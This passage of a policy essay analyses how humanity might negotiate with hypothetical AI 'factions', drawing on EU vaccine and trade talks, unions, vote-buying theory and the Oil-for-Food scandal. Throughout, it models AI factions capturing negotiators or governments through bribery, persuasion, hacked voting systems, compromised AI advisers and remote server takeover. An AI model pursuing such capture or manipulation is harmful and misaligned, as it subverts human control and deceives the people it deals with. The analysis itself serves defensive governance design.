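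But three bodies might together demand too much. If each insisted on 25 of the 60 units that Faction A would concede, they would ask for 75 and get nothing. Putnam described a similar problem in the Law of the Sea negotiations, where the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. He warned that if each group sets the position on its own issue, the other side will almost certainly reject the package. The bodies would therefore need some central authority to divide up their demands in advance.

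Some separate bodies would also keep their leverage longer than others. Faction A would need electricity every day, but once it had copied a medical dataset, the owners could no longer threaten to withhold it.

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose grouping bargainers by country. According to PYMNTS, they want middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to combine their markets. AI companies would get access only if they accepted independent audits and mandatory testing before deployment. The countries would also share testing facilities and prepare common red lines for a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

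The proposal relies on companies wanting customers. Faction A might not want any, but it would want chips and electricity, and a bloc that controlled enough of either could bargain with it. But the bloc would leave out the United States and China, and either country could offer the faction another deal.

It is doubtful that middle powers would hold together. *Hindustan Times' How to survive a predatory world order* describes one success. When President Trump threatened to take Greenland and impose tariffs on any country that stood in his way, European leaders backed Denmark and prepared to retaliate, financial markets reacted badly, and Trump settled for a stronger security pact. But the article finds more cases of weakness than of defiance, partly because these countries have different interests and don't agree on who should lead. India and Japan, both on LaForge and Orr's list, were missing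 from the September call for control of frontier AI when it was launched. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out that Britain was missing too, although its prime minister had promised to lead work on a global AI agreement.

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that people worried about AI should help middle powers pursue their national interests instead of global governance. A government that took this advice could still join a bloc that negotiated better terms for it, but it would probably leave once an AI faction offered it more.

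### When approval takes too long

International approval can take years. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that a UN expert group on cyber security first met in 2004 and produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015. The article concludes that such a process can't keep pace with AI. Faction A might revise its offer several times before delegates had translated the first one.

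Delay can help a negotiator. Schelling noted that someone who can't receive messages can't be talked out of a position. If Faction A needs servers this week and the assembly won't meet until next month, it may have to accept terms that the assembly has already approved. But delay hurts humans if the faction is becoming less dependent on them. Suppose the most it will concede starts at 60 units and falls by five each month. A deal worth 45 is still possible after three months, but not after four.

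The assembly could approve a range of deals in advance. For example, it could let the delegation sign any monthly lease that gives humans at least 45 units and gives the faction no weapons. Any other deal would have to wait for a vote. But this minimum binds the delegation most convincingly if it is public, and Faction A would then know exactly how little it needs to offer. Advance approval is also safe only for concessions that people can reverse, and even a monthly lease may not be reversible.

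Governments can shorten the vote without abolishing it. American negotiators once promised to remove a customs rule, but Congress failed to approve the change. A 1974 law then guaranteed that Congress would vote on trade deals without amending them. Putnam explains that this was meant to reassure other countries that Congress wouldn't change a finished agreement. An assembly could adopt the same rule for deals with AI factions, although delegates would still need time to understand what they were approving.

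### Vetoes and side deals

Anyone with a veto can demand something in return for not using it. Suppose twenty governments would share a deal worth 45 units equally, so each would get 2.25. If one of them threatens to block the deal unless it gets 10, the others might agree, because they would still have 35 units to share. But if five governments make the same demand, they ask for a total of 50 units, which is more than the deal is worth, and it collapses.

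A blocked deal can also drive governments to negotiate alone. If fifteen of the twenty governments want to accept Faction A's offer and five refuse, the fifteen may decide that the common position is no longer worth keeping. Faction A can then offer each of them a little more than that government would get by waiting. The faction will have more opportunities to make such separate deals when a common deal is harder to approve.

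Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity would reduce both problems while still setting a floor. It would also bind some governments to a deal they had voted against. If one of them was the United States or China, the other members might be unable to stop it from making its own arrangements.

Supporters of divided authority can fully answer that only if Faction A depends on a chokepoint, such as advanced chips, and the countries controlling it are willing to guard it. Otherwise, they may have to tolerate some side deals to avoid creating a stronger negotiator.

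### If the negotiator stops asking

A negotiator's officers could also evade the limits on their power. *The Ratification Premium* cites research on how democratic leaders get around constraints, for example by making deals with other elites or shaping policy so that voters find it harder to hold them accountable. The negotiator's officers might describe a permanent concession as a technical arrangement that needs no vote. They might also settle a deal privately with a few large governments and present it to the assembly when refusing would cause a crisis.

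Leaving other people in control of the resources would protect people better than written rules alone. If the officers ordered a data centre to run Faction A without approval, its owner could refuse to switch on the servers. An order would be harder to enforce if forty owners had to cooperate instead of one.

This protection weakens if the officers stop needing human cooperation. Faction A could take over the servers remotely, or give the officers machines that do the work of uncooperative engineers and soldiers. Physical switches would help against a remote takeover, but only if the people guarding them could hold out against the machines.

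Members might also become reluctant to use their powers after a successful deal. A government whose hospitals relied on Faction A's medicines would hesitate to cut off the delegation that maintained the supply.

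## What single negotiators have won for those they represented

Supporters of a single negotiator expect it to win better terms than people could get separately, whether it has full powers or answers to a ratifying body. Nobody has tested this with AI factions, but governments and workers have often let one body bargain for many. The European Union (EU) is a useful case because its members have negotiated together on some subjects and separately on others.

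### One vaccine buyer for 27 countries

In June 2020, governments were competing for COVID-19 vaccines that companies were still developing. All 27 EU countries agreed to let the European Commission, the EU's executive, sign contracts for them. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), the Commission had signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers by November 2021, for up to 4.6 billion doses at an expected cost of about €71 billion.

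The arrangement resembled a single negotiator whose deals must be ratified. A team of Commission officials and representatives of seven member states negotiated the contracts. A steering board with one member from every member state had to approve a contract before the Commission signed it, and the member states then ordered and paid for the doses themselves. But the board gave the negotiators no detailed mandate, and its minutes rarely recorded what the negotiators were discussing. The Commission told the auditors that the talks were urgent and that it had to avoid leaks.

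The negotiators would not compromise on one issue, liability for harm caused by the vaccines. The Commission said drug companies pressed them to copy the United States, which had released manufacturers from that liability. The negotiators refused, and patients kept the right to sue. But the member states promised to pay the compensation and legal costs in most cases, so the companies still avoided much of the financial risk.

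The EU paid an average of about €15 a dose. Britain, which bought alone, paid about £10, or roughly €12 at the time. The United States committed at least $28.2 billion for 1.7 billion doses, or about $17 (roughly €14) each. These averages can't show who bargained better, because the three bought different mixtures of vaccines at different times. If two buyers both paid €2 for one vaccine and €18 for another, a buyer with one-fifth of its order in the cheap vaccine would pay €14.80 a dose on average, while a buyer with two-fifths would pay €11.60. The auditors compared the three buyers' timing, contract terms and support for production, but not their prices.

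The EU did worse on delivery in early 2021. Britain had set up its vaccine task force two months before the EU's steering board existed. Four of Britain's five contracts gave it some form of priority, while none of the EU's eight advance contracts explicitly did. In the first three months of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses the EU expected. Extra deliveries from Pfizer and its partner BioNTech eventually covered the gap, but the EU vaccinated people more slowly than Britain and the United States in the first half of the year. By December, 80% of EU adults were fully vaccinated.

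Organising 27 countries probably caused some of the delay, but not all of it. The British and American teams included supply-chain experts, while the Commission hadn't considered which skills its negotiators would need. American law also let the government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. A country negotiating alone could have lacked these advantages too.

A more useful comparison would be with what each EU country would have got alone, but nobody can observe that. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had already started buying as a group. In June 2020 they reached a deal with AstraZeneca for up to 400 million doses, which the Commission then took over for all 27 countries. Those four might have managed well without the rest, but Malta or Latvia would have had much less to offer a manufacturer. Britain and the United States have large drug industries, so they are a poor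 guide to how such countries would have fared.

The EU's terms improved with practice. Four of the later contracts lowered the price if deliveries were late, and two of those signed in 2021 strengthened the EU's claim to priority. But a negotiator dealing with Faction A might not get a second chance to negotiate.

### The largest contract

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, conducted the preliminary talks for the largest contract herself. She negotiated with Pfizer in March 2021 without the joint team, which went against the Commission's decision on how to buy vaccines. The steering board had planned to meet scientific advisers about the following year's supply, but never did. In April the Commission presented the terms to the board, which agreed to proceed. The contract covered 900 million doses and an option on another 900 million, together about four doses for every person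 in the EU.

The auditors asked for records of the talks, their dates, the advice the Commission had received and the details of the agreed terms, but got none of it. The contract may still have been good, since the Commission said it chose Pfizer because the company could supply the EU reliably. But without this information, outsiders can't judge whether the usual team would have obtained a lower price or ordered fewer doses.

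The board had the formal power to refuse the terms, but by the time its members saw them, refusing would have disrupted a deal with the EU's most dependable supplier.

When Matina Stevi of The New York Times asked for the text messages that von der Leyen had exchanged with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, the Commission told her it did not have them. In May 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the Commission's refusal to give her access (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Access to documents*, 2025). The judges found that the Commission had "not sufficiently clarified whether the requested text messages were deleted" (Fortune, 2025). They ruled only on how the Commission had handled the request, not on whether the contract was a good deal.

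The Commission let the deadline for an appeal pass, according to *Commission misses deadline to appeal ‘Pfizergate’ judgment* (Eccles, 2025), but Stevi's victory did not produce the messages. In a letter of July 2025, described in heise online's *Pfizergate*, the Commission explained that von der Leyen's own head of cabinet, Björn Seibert, had read them in 2021, concluded that they only arranged telephone calls, and decided not to archive them. Von der Leyen had since changed phones several times, and nobody could recover the messages.

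The Commission had also blacked out some clauses in the vaccine contracts, along with the negotiators' names. In 2024 the General Court ruled against this too, and the Commission appealed. An adviser to the EU's highest court recommended rejecting the appeal, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Reuters. In June 2026, ntv's *EU-Kommission droht Niederlage im Streit um Corona-Verträge* (2026) described the Commission as facing a final defeat.

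Von der Leyen survived a vote of no confidence in the European Parliament after the ruling on her messages. The European Public Prosecutor's Office has been investigating the negotiations since 2024. UA.News' *Von der Leyen has not yet given personal explanations to EPPO*, relaying a Politico report, notes that the allegations don't establish guilt. The Commission says it has cooperated extensively and that von der Leyen is ready to answer the remaining questions.

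Auditors, judges, journalists, legislators and prosecutors could all question the negotiator's conduct, which is more scrutiny than most proposals for an AI negotiator include. But more than five years after the largest contract, the public still did not have a full account of how von der Leyen had negotiated it.

### When Europe's single voice helped

The EU has bargained over trade as one party since the 1960s. In *What Single Voice*, Meunier studied three of the EU's disputes with the United States in the 1990s. She found that a common position helps most when the other side wants the EU to change something, especially if every member has a veto.

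Putnam described this advantage of a small win-set, the range of deals that a negotiator's own side would accept. If one member will veto any cut in farm subsidies above 10%, the EU can offer the United States at most 10%. The most reluctant country sets the limit, but it bargains with the weight of the whole EU.

Meunier adds that this holds only when the EU is defending an existing policy. If the EU instead wants the United States to open its markets, the Americans can keep them closed by doing nothing. The members' veto then weakens the EU, because the United States needs to win over only one member to end the campaign.

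The farm talks most clearly supported the first half of this theory. In November 1992 the Commission's negotiators agreed to cut the volume of subsidised farm exports by 21%. France accused them of exceeding their mandate and threatened a veto. In September 1993, EU ministers decided to supervise the negotiators closely and to approve the final trade agreement by consensus. The American president's authority to conclude the wider talks was about to expire, so his officials reopened the farm deal. The final version let the EU export an extra eight million tons of grain.

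Meunier counts this as stronger bargaining because the United States got less, but Europeans as a whole may not have gained more. Most member governments had opposed reopening the deal, and Britain and the Netherlands, which paid more into the farm budget than they got back, had wanted the talks to limit its costs. The extra exports mostly benefited the country that had complained loudest. A negotiator for all humans bound by a unanimity rule could have the same problem. If one government insisted on keeping its own leases with Faction A, the others might have to defend a position they disliked.

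The second dispute was over government purchasing. An EU directive gave European suppliers a price advantage in bidding for contracts in sectors such as energy and telecommunications. The EU offered to drop it if the United States stopped favouring American suppliers. In June 1993 Germany secretly agreed with the United States to ignore the directive in telecommunications, and American officials publicised the deal in order to divide the Europeans.

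This failed because the Commission treated Germany's deal as illegal and the EU, which was deciding by majority vote, could continue without Germany. In the agreement of April 1994, the United States accepted several European demands, while the EU withdrew the telecommunications concessions the Americans had wanted most. The EU was demanding change, which is a weak position under Meunier's theory, but it had made the status quo worse for the United States by threatening to shut American firms out.

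In the third dispute, the EU had no common position to defend. The United States wanted to deregulate flights across the Atlantic, which France, Germany and Britain resisted. American officials went to smaller countries first and signed an agreement with the Netherlands in 1992. Others followed, although the EU's transport commissioner pleaded with them not to. Member governments didn't let the Commission negotiate until 1996, and then only on secondary issues. By that time, the United States already had much of what it wanted.

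Meunier concludes that the Americans would have found this harder if the EU had bargained as a whole under unanimity, which is plausible but counterfactual. The smaller countries also had their own reasons to negotiate separately. Their airlines had few domestic routes and wanted more international ones, so the Dutch may have been glad to escape a common position that France or Britain would have controlled.

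These cases are too few to measure how much unity helps, but they suggest that it depends on what is being negotiated. If Faction A asks for server space, humans can preserve the status quo by refusing together. If Faction A has already seized a power grid and humans want it back, unity helps only if humans can impose consequences on Faction A for keeping it.

### The tariff deal of 2025

In July 2025 von der Leyen, as the EU's single negotiator, accepted terms that many Europeans thought poor. She and President Trump agreed that most European goods entering the United States would face a 15% tariff, while the EU would abolish its own tariffs on American industrial goods. The deal was better than the 30% tariff Trump had threatened, but much worse than the arrangement before he took office.

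Britain, which had left the EU and negotiated alone, secured a basic tariff of 10%. Switzerland, also negotiating alone, faced 39% that August before reaching a deal for 15% in November. Neither country is a fair comparison for judging whether unity helped the EU, although unity looks harmful beside Britain's result and helpful for a few months beside Switzerland's. Trump was particularly concerned about countries that sold more goods to the United States than they bought from it, which was true of the EU and Switzerland but not of Britain.

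Meunier's distinction helps explain the result. Once Trump had raised tariffs, the EU was asking him to lower them, and he could refuse by doing nothing. The EU had prepared retaliatory tariffs on American goods, which might have changed his calculation as the purchasing directive had changed that of the United States in the 1990s, but it suspended them. Member governments disagreed about the risk of a trade war, and many relied on American military protection. A negotiator that speaks for everyone can still have little leverage if those it represents are unwilling to carry out its threats.

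### What unions add to pay

Under American labour law, when most workers in a bargaining unit vote for a union, it negotiates for all of them, including those who voted against it. The employer can't bypass the union by making separate deals with individual workers.

Farber, Herbst, Kuziemko and colleagues assembled American household surveys going back to 1936 for *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021). Households with a union member earned roughly 10–20% more than similar households without one, and this gap stayed fairly steady for decades. But unions may not have caused the whole gap. They may find it easier to organise profitable firms that would pay well anyway, and employers who must pay union wages may choose more productive workers.

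In *The Effect of Unions on the Structure of Wages*, Card (1996) used data on the same American workers over time and allowed for differences in productivity that surveys don't record. He found that unions raised pay more for workers with fewer measured skills. Critics of a single negotiator for humanity expect the reverse, that the weaker people it represents would gain less. Because gains differ among workers, a union's average gain doesn't show how much each group gained.

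DiNardo and Lee (2004), in *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers*, better separated the effect of a union from the kind of firm that attracts one. They compared American workplaces where a union barely won an election between 1984 and 1999 with those where it barely lost. Such close results are largely a matter of chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. They found that the union's effect on wages was close to zero.

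The study shows how little the legal right to represent everyone may achieve by itself, but it doesn't prove that unions never raise pay. A union that wins by one vote may struggle to organise a strike, while one with nearly everyone's support could shut the workplace down. The sole right to represent humanity would probably achieve equally little for a negotiator that couldn't withhold anything Faction A needed. Even a strong negotiator couldn't get more than the faction would lose by walking away.

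### Courts, elections and the right to leave

All of these negotiators faced opponents that courts or voters could restrain. When AstraZeneca fell behind on deliveries, the Commission sued. In June 2021 a Brussels court found that the company had intentionally broken its contract by using certain factories to supply Britain first. It ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The two sides then settled on a new schedule, and the Commission dropped its claims for compensation. Faction A might ignore such an order, and enforcing it could require the shutdown that the negotiations were meant to avoid.

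Courts can also hold those represented to a deal they regret. In April 2022 Poland refused to take more of the Pfizer vaccines it had ordered. Mediafax's *Polonia obligată să respecte contractul vaccinurilor COVID cu Pfizer* reports that Poland cited the changed state of the pandemic, the economic effects of the war in Ukraine and the danger of one producer dominating the market. Romania also refused some of its doses, and Pfizer sued both countries.

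On 1 April 2026 a Brussels court ordered Poland to pay €1.3 billion and Romania €600 million, according to Ernst's *Brussels court rules Romania should pay EUR 600 mln for canceled Pfizer*. Poland's health minister said that about 64 million doses would have to be destroyed, so Poland would pay about €20 for each one. Poland has appealed, according to Jurnalul's *Polonia se apără de Pfizer, România a ignorat și viciile de procedură* (2026).

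EU officials had negotiated the contract, but a Polish government had accepted it. By the time the court ruled, voters had replaced that government, but Poland still owed the money. The new government blamed the old one for ordering too many doses. Members of the former ruling party replied that the EU and the drug companies had put Poland under intense pressure.

People in all these cases also had ways to leave. Workers can vote a union out or take another job, and Britain left the EU. Leaving was sometimes slow and expensive, but the possibility gave the negotiator a reason to keep its members satisfied. A negotiator for all humans would have less reason, because nobody could move outside its authority. Thiel made the same point about a world state. A government might still withdraw, but that would not protect its people from a dangerous deal the negotiator had already made.

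## Whether one negotiator is easier to capture than many

A faction that captured a negotiator with full powers would gain everything humanity had entrusted to the negotiator. If twenty governments bargained separately, capturing one would give the faction only what that government controlled. But the faction would have twenty chances to succeed, and one success might be enough.

### One target or twenty

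Suppose, for illustration, that Faction A has a 10% chance of capturing any body it targets. With a single negotiator, humanity has a 10% chance of losing everything. With twenty independent governments, the chance that all of them resist is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. Faction A therefore has about an 88% chance of capturing at least one government, but its chance of capturing all twenty is one in a hundred billion billion.

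On average, it would capture two of the twenty governments. If each controlled a twentieth of what mattered, the average loss would be 10% under either arrangement. A single negotiator would usually lose nothing and occasionally lose everything, while the twenty governments would usually lose a little.

That comparison changes if one government can give Faction A all it needs, such as a single large data centre that would make it unstoppable. The twenty governments then face an 88% chance of disaster, compared with 10% for the negotiator. To match the negotiator, each government would have to cut its own risk from 10% to about 0.5%. If Faction A needed the help of at least five governments, its chance of success would be only 4%, and dividing authority would be safer.

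The 10% figure for a single negotiator also depends on the negotiator being able to prevent side deals. The twenty governments would still have data centres that a faction might want. If any of them could secretly help Faction A, the negotiator would be a twenty-first target, and the chance of at least one capture would rise to 89%.

On the other hand, the example makes the governments look safer than they are, because Faction A may not need to capture a government that is free to make a deal with it. Its ministers may accept an attractive offer even if they are honest.

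Some negotiating bodies would probably also be easier to capture than others. A single negotiator could afford better security than most governments, but it would attract stronger attacks. Forethought found it unclear which effect would matter more for a merged AGI project.

### When one method works on everyone

The twenty governments were assumed to resist or succumb independently. This is unrealistic when a single AI system uses the same methods on all of them. If it finds a flaw in security software that every government uses, it can break into all of them in one night. The faction could also capture them all at once by gaining control of an AI model they all rely on for advice.

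In the extreme case, the method has a 10% chance of working on everyone and otherwise works on no one, so twenty governments are no safer than one negotiator. A more moderate assumption is that Faction A has a 5% chance of finding a method that works on everyone. Otherwise, it has about a 5.3% chance of capturing each government separately, which keeps the overall risk to each government at 10%.

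| Governments the faction needs | Chance of success if captures are independent | Chance of success if one method may work on all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 68% |
| 2 | 61% | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 13% |
| 4 | 13% | 7% |
| 5 | 4% | 5% |
| 11 | less than one in a million | 5% |
| 20 | practically zero | 5% |

If governments share a weakness, Faction A is less likely to capture at least one of them, because its successes tend to happen together. But the shared weakness also removes most of the protection that dividing authority gives against losing a majority. Dividing authority still halves the risk of losing everything, from 10% to 5%, but this is a much smaller reduction than in the first calculation.

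Governments could reduce the shared risk by using different software, advisers and procedures. Twenty governments that copied one another's systems would lose much of the benefit of being separate.

### How well AI persuades people

Persuasion is one method that might work on many people at once. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers published their plans in advance.

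In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

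The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

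Practising against the AI didn't help the debaters much. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the improvement in the debaters' own results was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which cut its checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

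A fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do with their money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by 21 pence.

These results give some support to the fear that one method could work on many targets. Hackenburg and colleagues grouped participants by characteristics such as age and political views, and AI did clearly better than humans in 45 of the 49 groups. But about half of the policies' opponents did not change sides. A method can work on every kind of person and still fail on many individuals, so the results don't imply that twenty governments would all give in.

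The experiments are weak evidence about trained negotiators, because the people being persuaded were paid survey participants with no advisers, discussing questions on which they had little at stake. A negotiator would know that Faction A wanted something, could ask colleagues to check its claims, and might need to be persuaded to betray people instead of to rate a policy differently. AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the topic, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0, which suggests that expertise helps a little.

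Voters in a referendum on a deal would be much more like the participants. The effect on them might not last. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But a faction that wanted a deal ratified would only need voters to stay persuaded until polling day, and it could talk to them every week until then.

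A delegation could use the finding about speed by accepting only short written offers, at most one a day, and having its staff check every factual claim before anyone replied. One office could follow this rule more easily than twenty governments and their citizens could. But even a slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater. And if the staff relied on an AI adviser to check the claims, a faction could capture the delegation through that adviser.

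### The price of a negotiator

A faction doesn't need to be especially persuasive to bribe someone. Suppose Faction A wants a concession that would cost humanity a trillion dollars. If eight billion people share the loss equally, each loses $125, including the officer who signs the deal. If the officer is selfish, a bribe has to cover only that $125 and the risk of getting caught.

Suppose someone has a 10% chance of exposing the bribe, and exposure would cost the officer the equivalent of $5 million in lost income and liberty. The officer would then accept slightly more than $500,000, even if exposure made the deal fail. Faction A could buy a trillion-dollar concession for less than a millionth of its value. An honest officer would refuse, but the faction can keep looking for an officer who would accept.

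Requiring nine officers to sign protects against bribery mainly by making exposure more likely. If each officer has an independent 10% chance of exposing the bribery, Faction A's chance of keeping it secret falls from 90% with one officer to about 39% with nine. The greater risk would also raise each officer's price to about $3.1 million, but the total of about $28 million is still very little compared with a trillion dollars.

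This protection is weaker if the signatories are old friends, or if one senior official chose them all, because they are more likely to stay silent together. Someone also has to expose a bribe before the deal does its damage. If Faction A receives weapons on the day of signing, learning about the bribe a year later may help nobody.

A minister in one of twenty governments could be just as cheap to bribe as a single negotiator, since the minister would also bear little of the loss. If Faction A needs only one data centre, it can choose the country with the fewest people who might expose the bribe.

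### How to buy a committee for almost nothing

Nine signatories protect humanity because all nine have to agree. A body that decides by majority vote may be far cheaper to corrupt. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) illustrates this with three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and cover it with houses. The sale would leave all three neighbours worse off, and it needs two votes to pass.

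The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss of the green space if that neighbour's vote is decisive. Each neighbour then reasons that if the other two both vote yes, the sale will go through anyway, and if they both vote no, it will fail anyway, so in either case it is better to take the penny. If the other two split, a yes vote decides the matter, but the developer will pay for the loss.

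Voting yes is therefore best in every case, and all three neighbours do it. The sale needed only two votes, so nobody's vote was decisive, and the developer owes three pennies. Talking beforehand would not help the neighbours unless they could make a binding agreement.

Faction A could make the same promise to an assembly that was voting on a deal. A larger assembly wouldn't prevent this, and neither would requiring a three-quarters majority, although that rule might lead to better terms in an honest negotiation. The scheme works under any rule short of unanimity, as long as Faction A can bribe more members than it needs to pass the deal. Under unanimity, every vote is decisive, so Faction A would have to compensate every member.

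A few incorruptible members can make a large-majority rule nearly as good as unanimity. If ten of 100 delegates would never take a bribe and a deal needs 90 votes, Faction A needs all of the other 90. Because each of them is decisive, it has to pay them all in full.

Dal Bó also considers letting members change the voting rule to unanimity by secret ballot after hearing the offers. This prevents the outsider from buying the committee for nothing. The protection is greatest if any one member can demand the change, but that gives every member a veto, and vetoes bring delay and extortion.

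Secret voting makes bribery more expensive because an outsider can't see whose vote was decisive. The outsider instead has to compensate a majority of the members, with payments that depend on the result. But secrecy also prevents citizens from punishing representatives who sell their votes.

Which effect matters more depends on what the representatives care about. Suppose three delegates would each lose 100 if a bad deal passed, and 10 if they lost their seats. If they vote in public, citizens remove only those who supported the deal. Faction A can offer each delegate 10 for the lost seat, plus another 100 if that delegate's vote is decisive. When all three accept, no single vote is decisive, so Faction A pays only 30 in total. If they vote in secret, citizens remove all three when the deal passes. Faction A then has to pay two of them 110 each, or 220 in total.

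Now suppose each delegate would lose only 10 from the deal but 100 from losing their seat. Buying the committee costs 220 whether the delegates vote in public or in secret. Public voting is then better, because citizens can remove the corrupt delegates and keep the honest ones, but this works only if citizens can recognise a bad deal.

An AI may be able to see how delegates vote even when the ballot is secret from other people. Faction A could break into the voting system, or might only have to claim that it had. In *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, Ascencio and Chang (2024) argue that politicians can weaken voters' trust in a secret ballot just by offering to buy their votes. Counting paper ballots in front of all the delegates would make Faction A's claim harder to believe.

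Rumours of bribery can also make votes cheaper to buy. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* analyses how bribing more members than necessary makes each one less likely to cast the deciding vote, so that each accepts a smaller bribe. Its example is Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who, according to testimony, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

Buying the vote for almost nothing depends on some strong assumptions. The delegates must have no moral objection to taking the money, and they must believe that Faction A would pay the large sum if it came due. An AI that struggles to make believable promises to governments may struggle to make them to delegates too. The price also rises if Faction B offers bribes for a no vote, although Dal Bó notes that even a small cost of entering the contest may keep a second briber away.

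### The Oil-for-Food programme

The United Nations ran the Oil-for-Food programme on behalf of many states while Iraq's government tried to corrupt it. The programme let Iraq sell oil despite international sanctions, and exports began in December 1996. The money went into an account controlled by the UN, and Iraq could spend it only on food, medicine and other approved purposes. The programme relieved a serious food crisis and probably saved many lives.

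The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) is the final report of an investigation led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank. Under the programme, Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and the investigators found illegal surcharges on the contracts of 139 of them. Iraq also bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies, and the investigators found kickbacks on the contracts of 2,253 of them. Iraq received about $1.8 billion from the surcharges and kickbacks. Some companies may not have known that their agents were making these payments.

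The UN let Iraq choose its own buyers and suppliers, and Saddam Hussein's government favoured companies from countries that might help end the sanctions. Companies from Russia, which had a permanent seat on the Security Council, received almost a third of the oil. Iraq also gave oil to American companies in the hope of softening US policy, then transferred it to Russian ones when the policy didn't change. Faction A could do the same with medicines or software if a negotiator let it decide who received them.

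Iraq also tried to influence the talks that set up the programme. According to the inquiry's statement in ReliefWeb's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, Iraq paid two intermediaries well over $1 million, hoping to make the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, more flexible. The investigators found no evidence that he received or agreed to receive any of the money.

Investigators concluded that the programme's director, Benon Sevan, had corruptly benefited from oil allocations between 1998 and 2001. Sevan denied wrongdoing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-U.N. Officials Accused of Graft*, investigators alleged that an oil dealer paid him to steer contracts to the dealer's company. They traced $580,000 from the company to an intermediary, who then deposited $147,184 in New York. The deposits equal about $2 for every million dollars of oil sold under the programme. The payments seem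 to have bought help for one trader, not control of the whole programme.

The case doesn't clearly favour one body or many. Sevan's conduct shows how little it can cost to corrupt a senior official, but most of the illegal money came through thousands of separate companies competing for Iraq's business. Authority over the programme was also divided. The Security Council kept much of the administrative control through a committee of its members, and the inquiry concluded that neither the Council nor UN officials were fully in charge.

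Iraq also earned much more from trade outside the programme than from corruption within it. The inquiry estimated that Iraq smuggled $10.99 billion worth of oil, about six times its illegal income from surcharges and kickbacks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*, a similar total from a CIA investigation covers 1990 to 2003, so some of the smuggling may have happened before the programme began. Iraq's trading partners included Jordan, Turkey, Syria and Egypt, and members of the Security Council, including the United States, often knew about the trade. These were in effect side deals that the powers behind the common position chose to tolerate.

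One honest person did stop one of the schemes. Two companies bribed a UN oil inspector to let them load more oil than the UN had authorised, but they managed it only twice because the tanker's captain alerted the authorities.

The larger schemes lasted for years even though many people knew about them. UN officials warned oil traders in late 2000 that surcharges were illegal, and most people in the market knew that Iraq was demanding them. Companies that wanted contracts had little reason to complain, and some wrote false assurances into their paperwork. The bank holding the UN's money also financed many of the oil buyers, so it had a commercial reason to keep their secrets. If each of the 2,253 companies with tainted supply contracts had even a 1% chance of ending the kickbacks, independent of the others, the kickbacks would almost certainly have stopped early. The 61% calculation for nine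 signatories could be wrong for the same reason, since people who profit from a scheme may all stay silent, and exposure achieves little if nobody acts on it.

The full extent became public only after the American-led invasion of 2003 removed Saddam Hussein. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the Iraqi newspaper Al-Mada published a list of about 270 alleged recipients of oil in January 2004, which it attributed to records of the state oil company. Volcker's inquiry began that April. It based its figures for illegal payments mainly on information from Iraqi ministries, together with records from banks and some of the companies.

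Investigators of a corrupt deal with Faction A could search the negotiator's files if the officers had kept them, but the Commission did not keep von der Leyen's text messages. Much of the evidence against Iraq, however, came from the files of its own government, which had collected the money. Investigators could probably get Faction A's equivalent records only if it handed them over or people had already defeated it.

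## Whether the power could be taken back

Suppose governments create a full-powers negotiator to deal with Factions A and B, and give it a five-year term. When the term ends, its officers say the talks have reached a dangerous stage and ask for two more years. The governments can safely refuse only if they still have some way to make the officers leave.

### Emergency powers that were meant to end

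In an emergency, one of the Roman Republic's two consuls, its chief elected officials, could name a dictator. The dictator took command for a particular task and had to leave office within six months. As far as the surviving histories show, early dictators usually did, often well before the deadline.

The six-month limit failed once generals had armies that were more loyal to them than to the state. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC after winning a civil war, and the law that gave him the office set no time limit. He stepped down voluntarily a few years later. Julius Caesar, who also won a civil war, became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators killed him weeks later. Both men were strong enough to obtain the office without the six-month limit, so neither had to break it.

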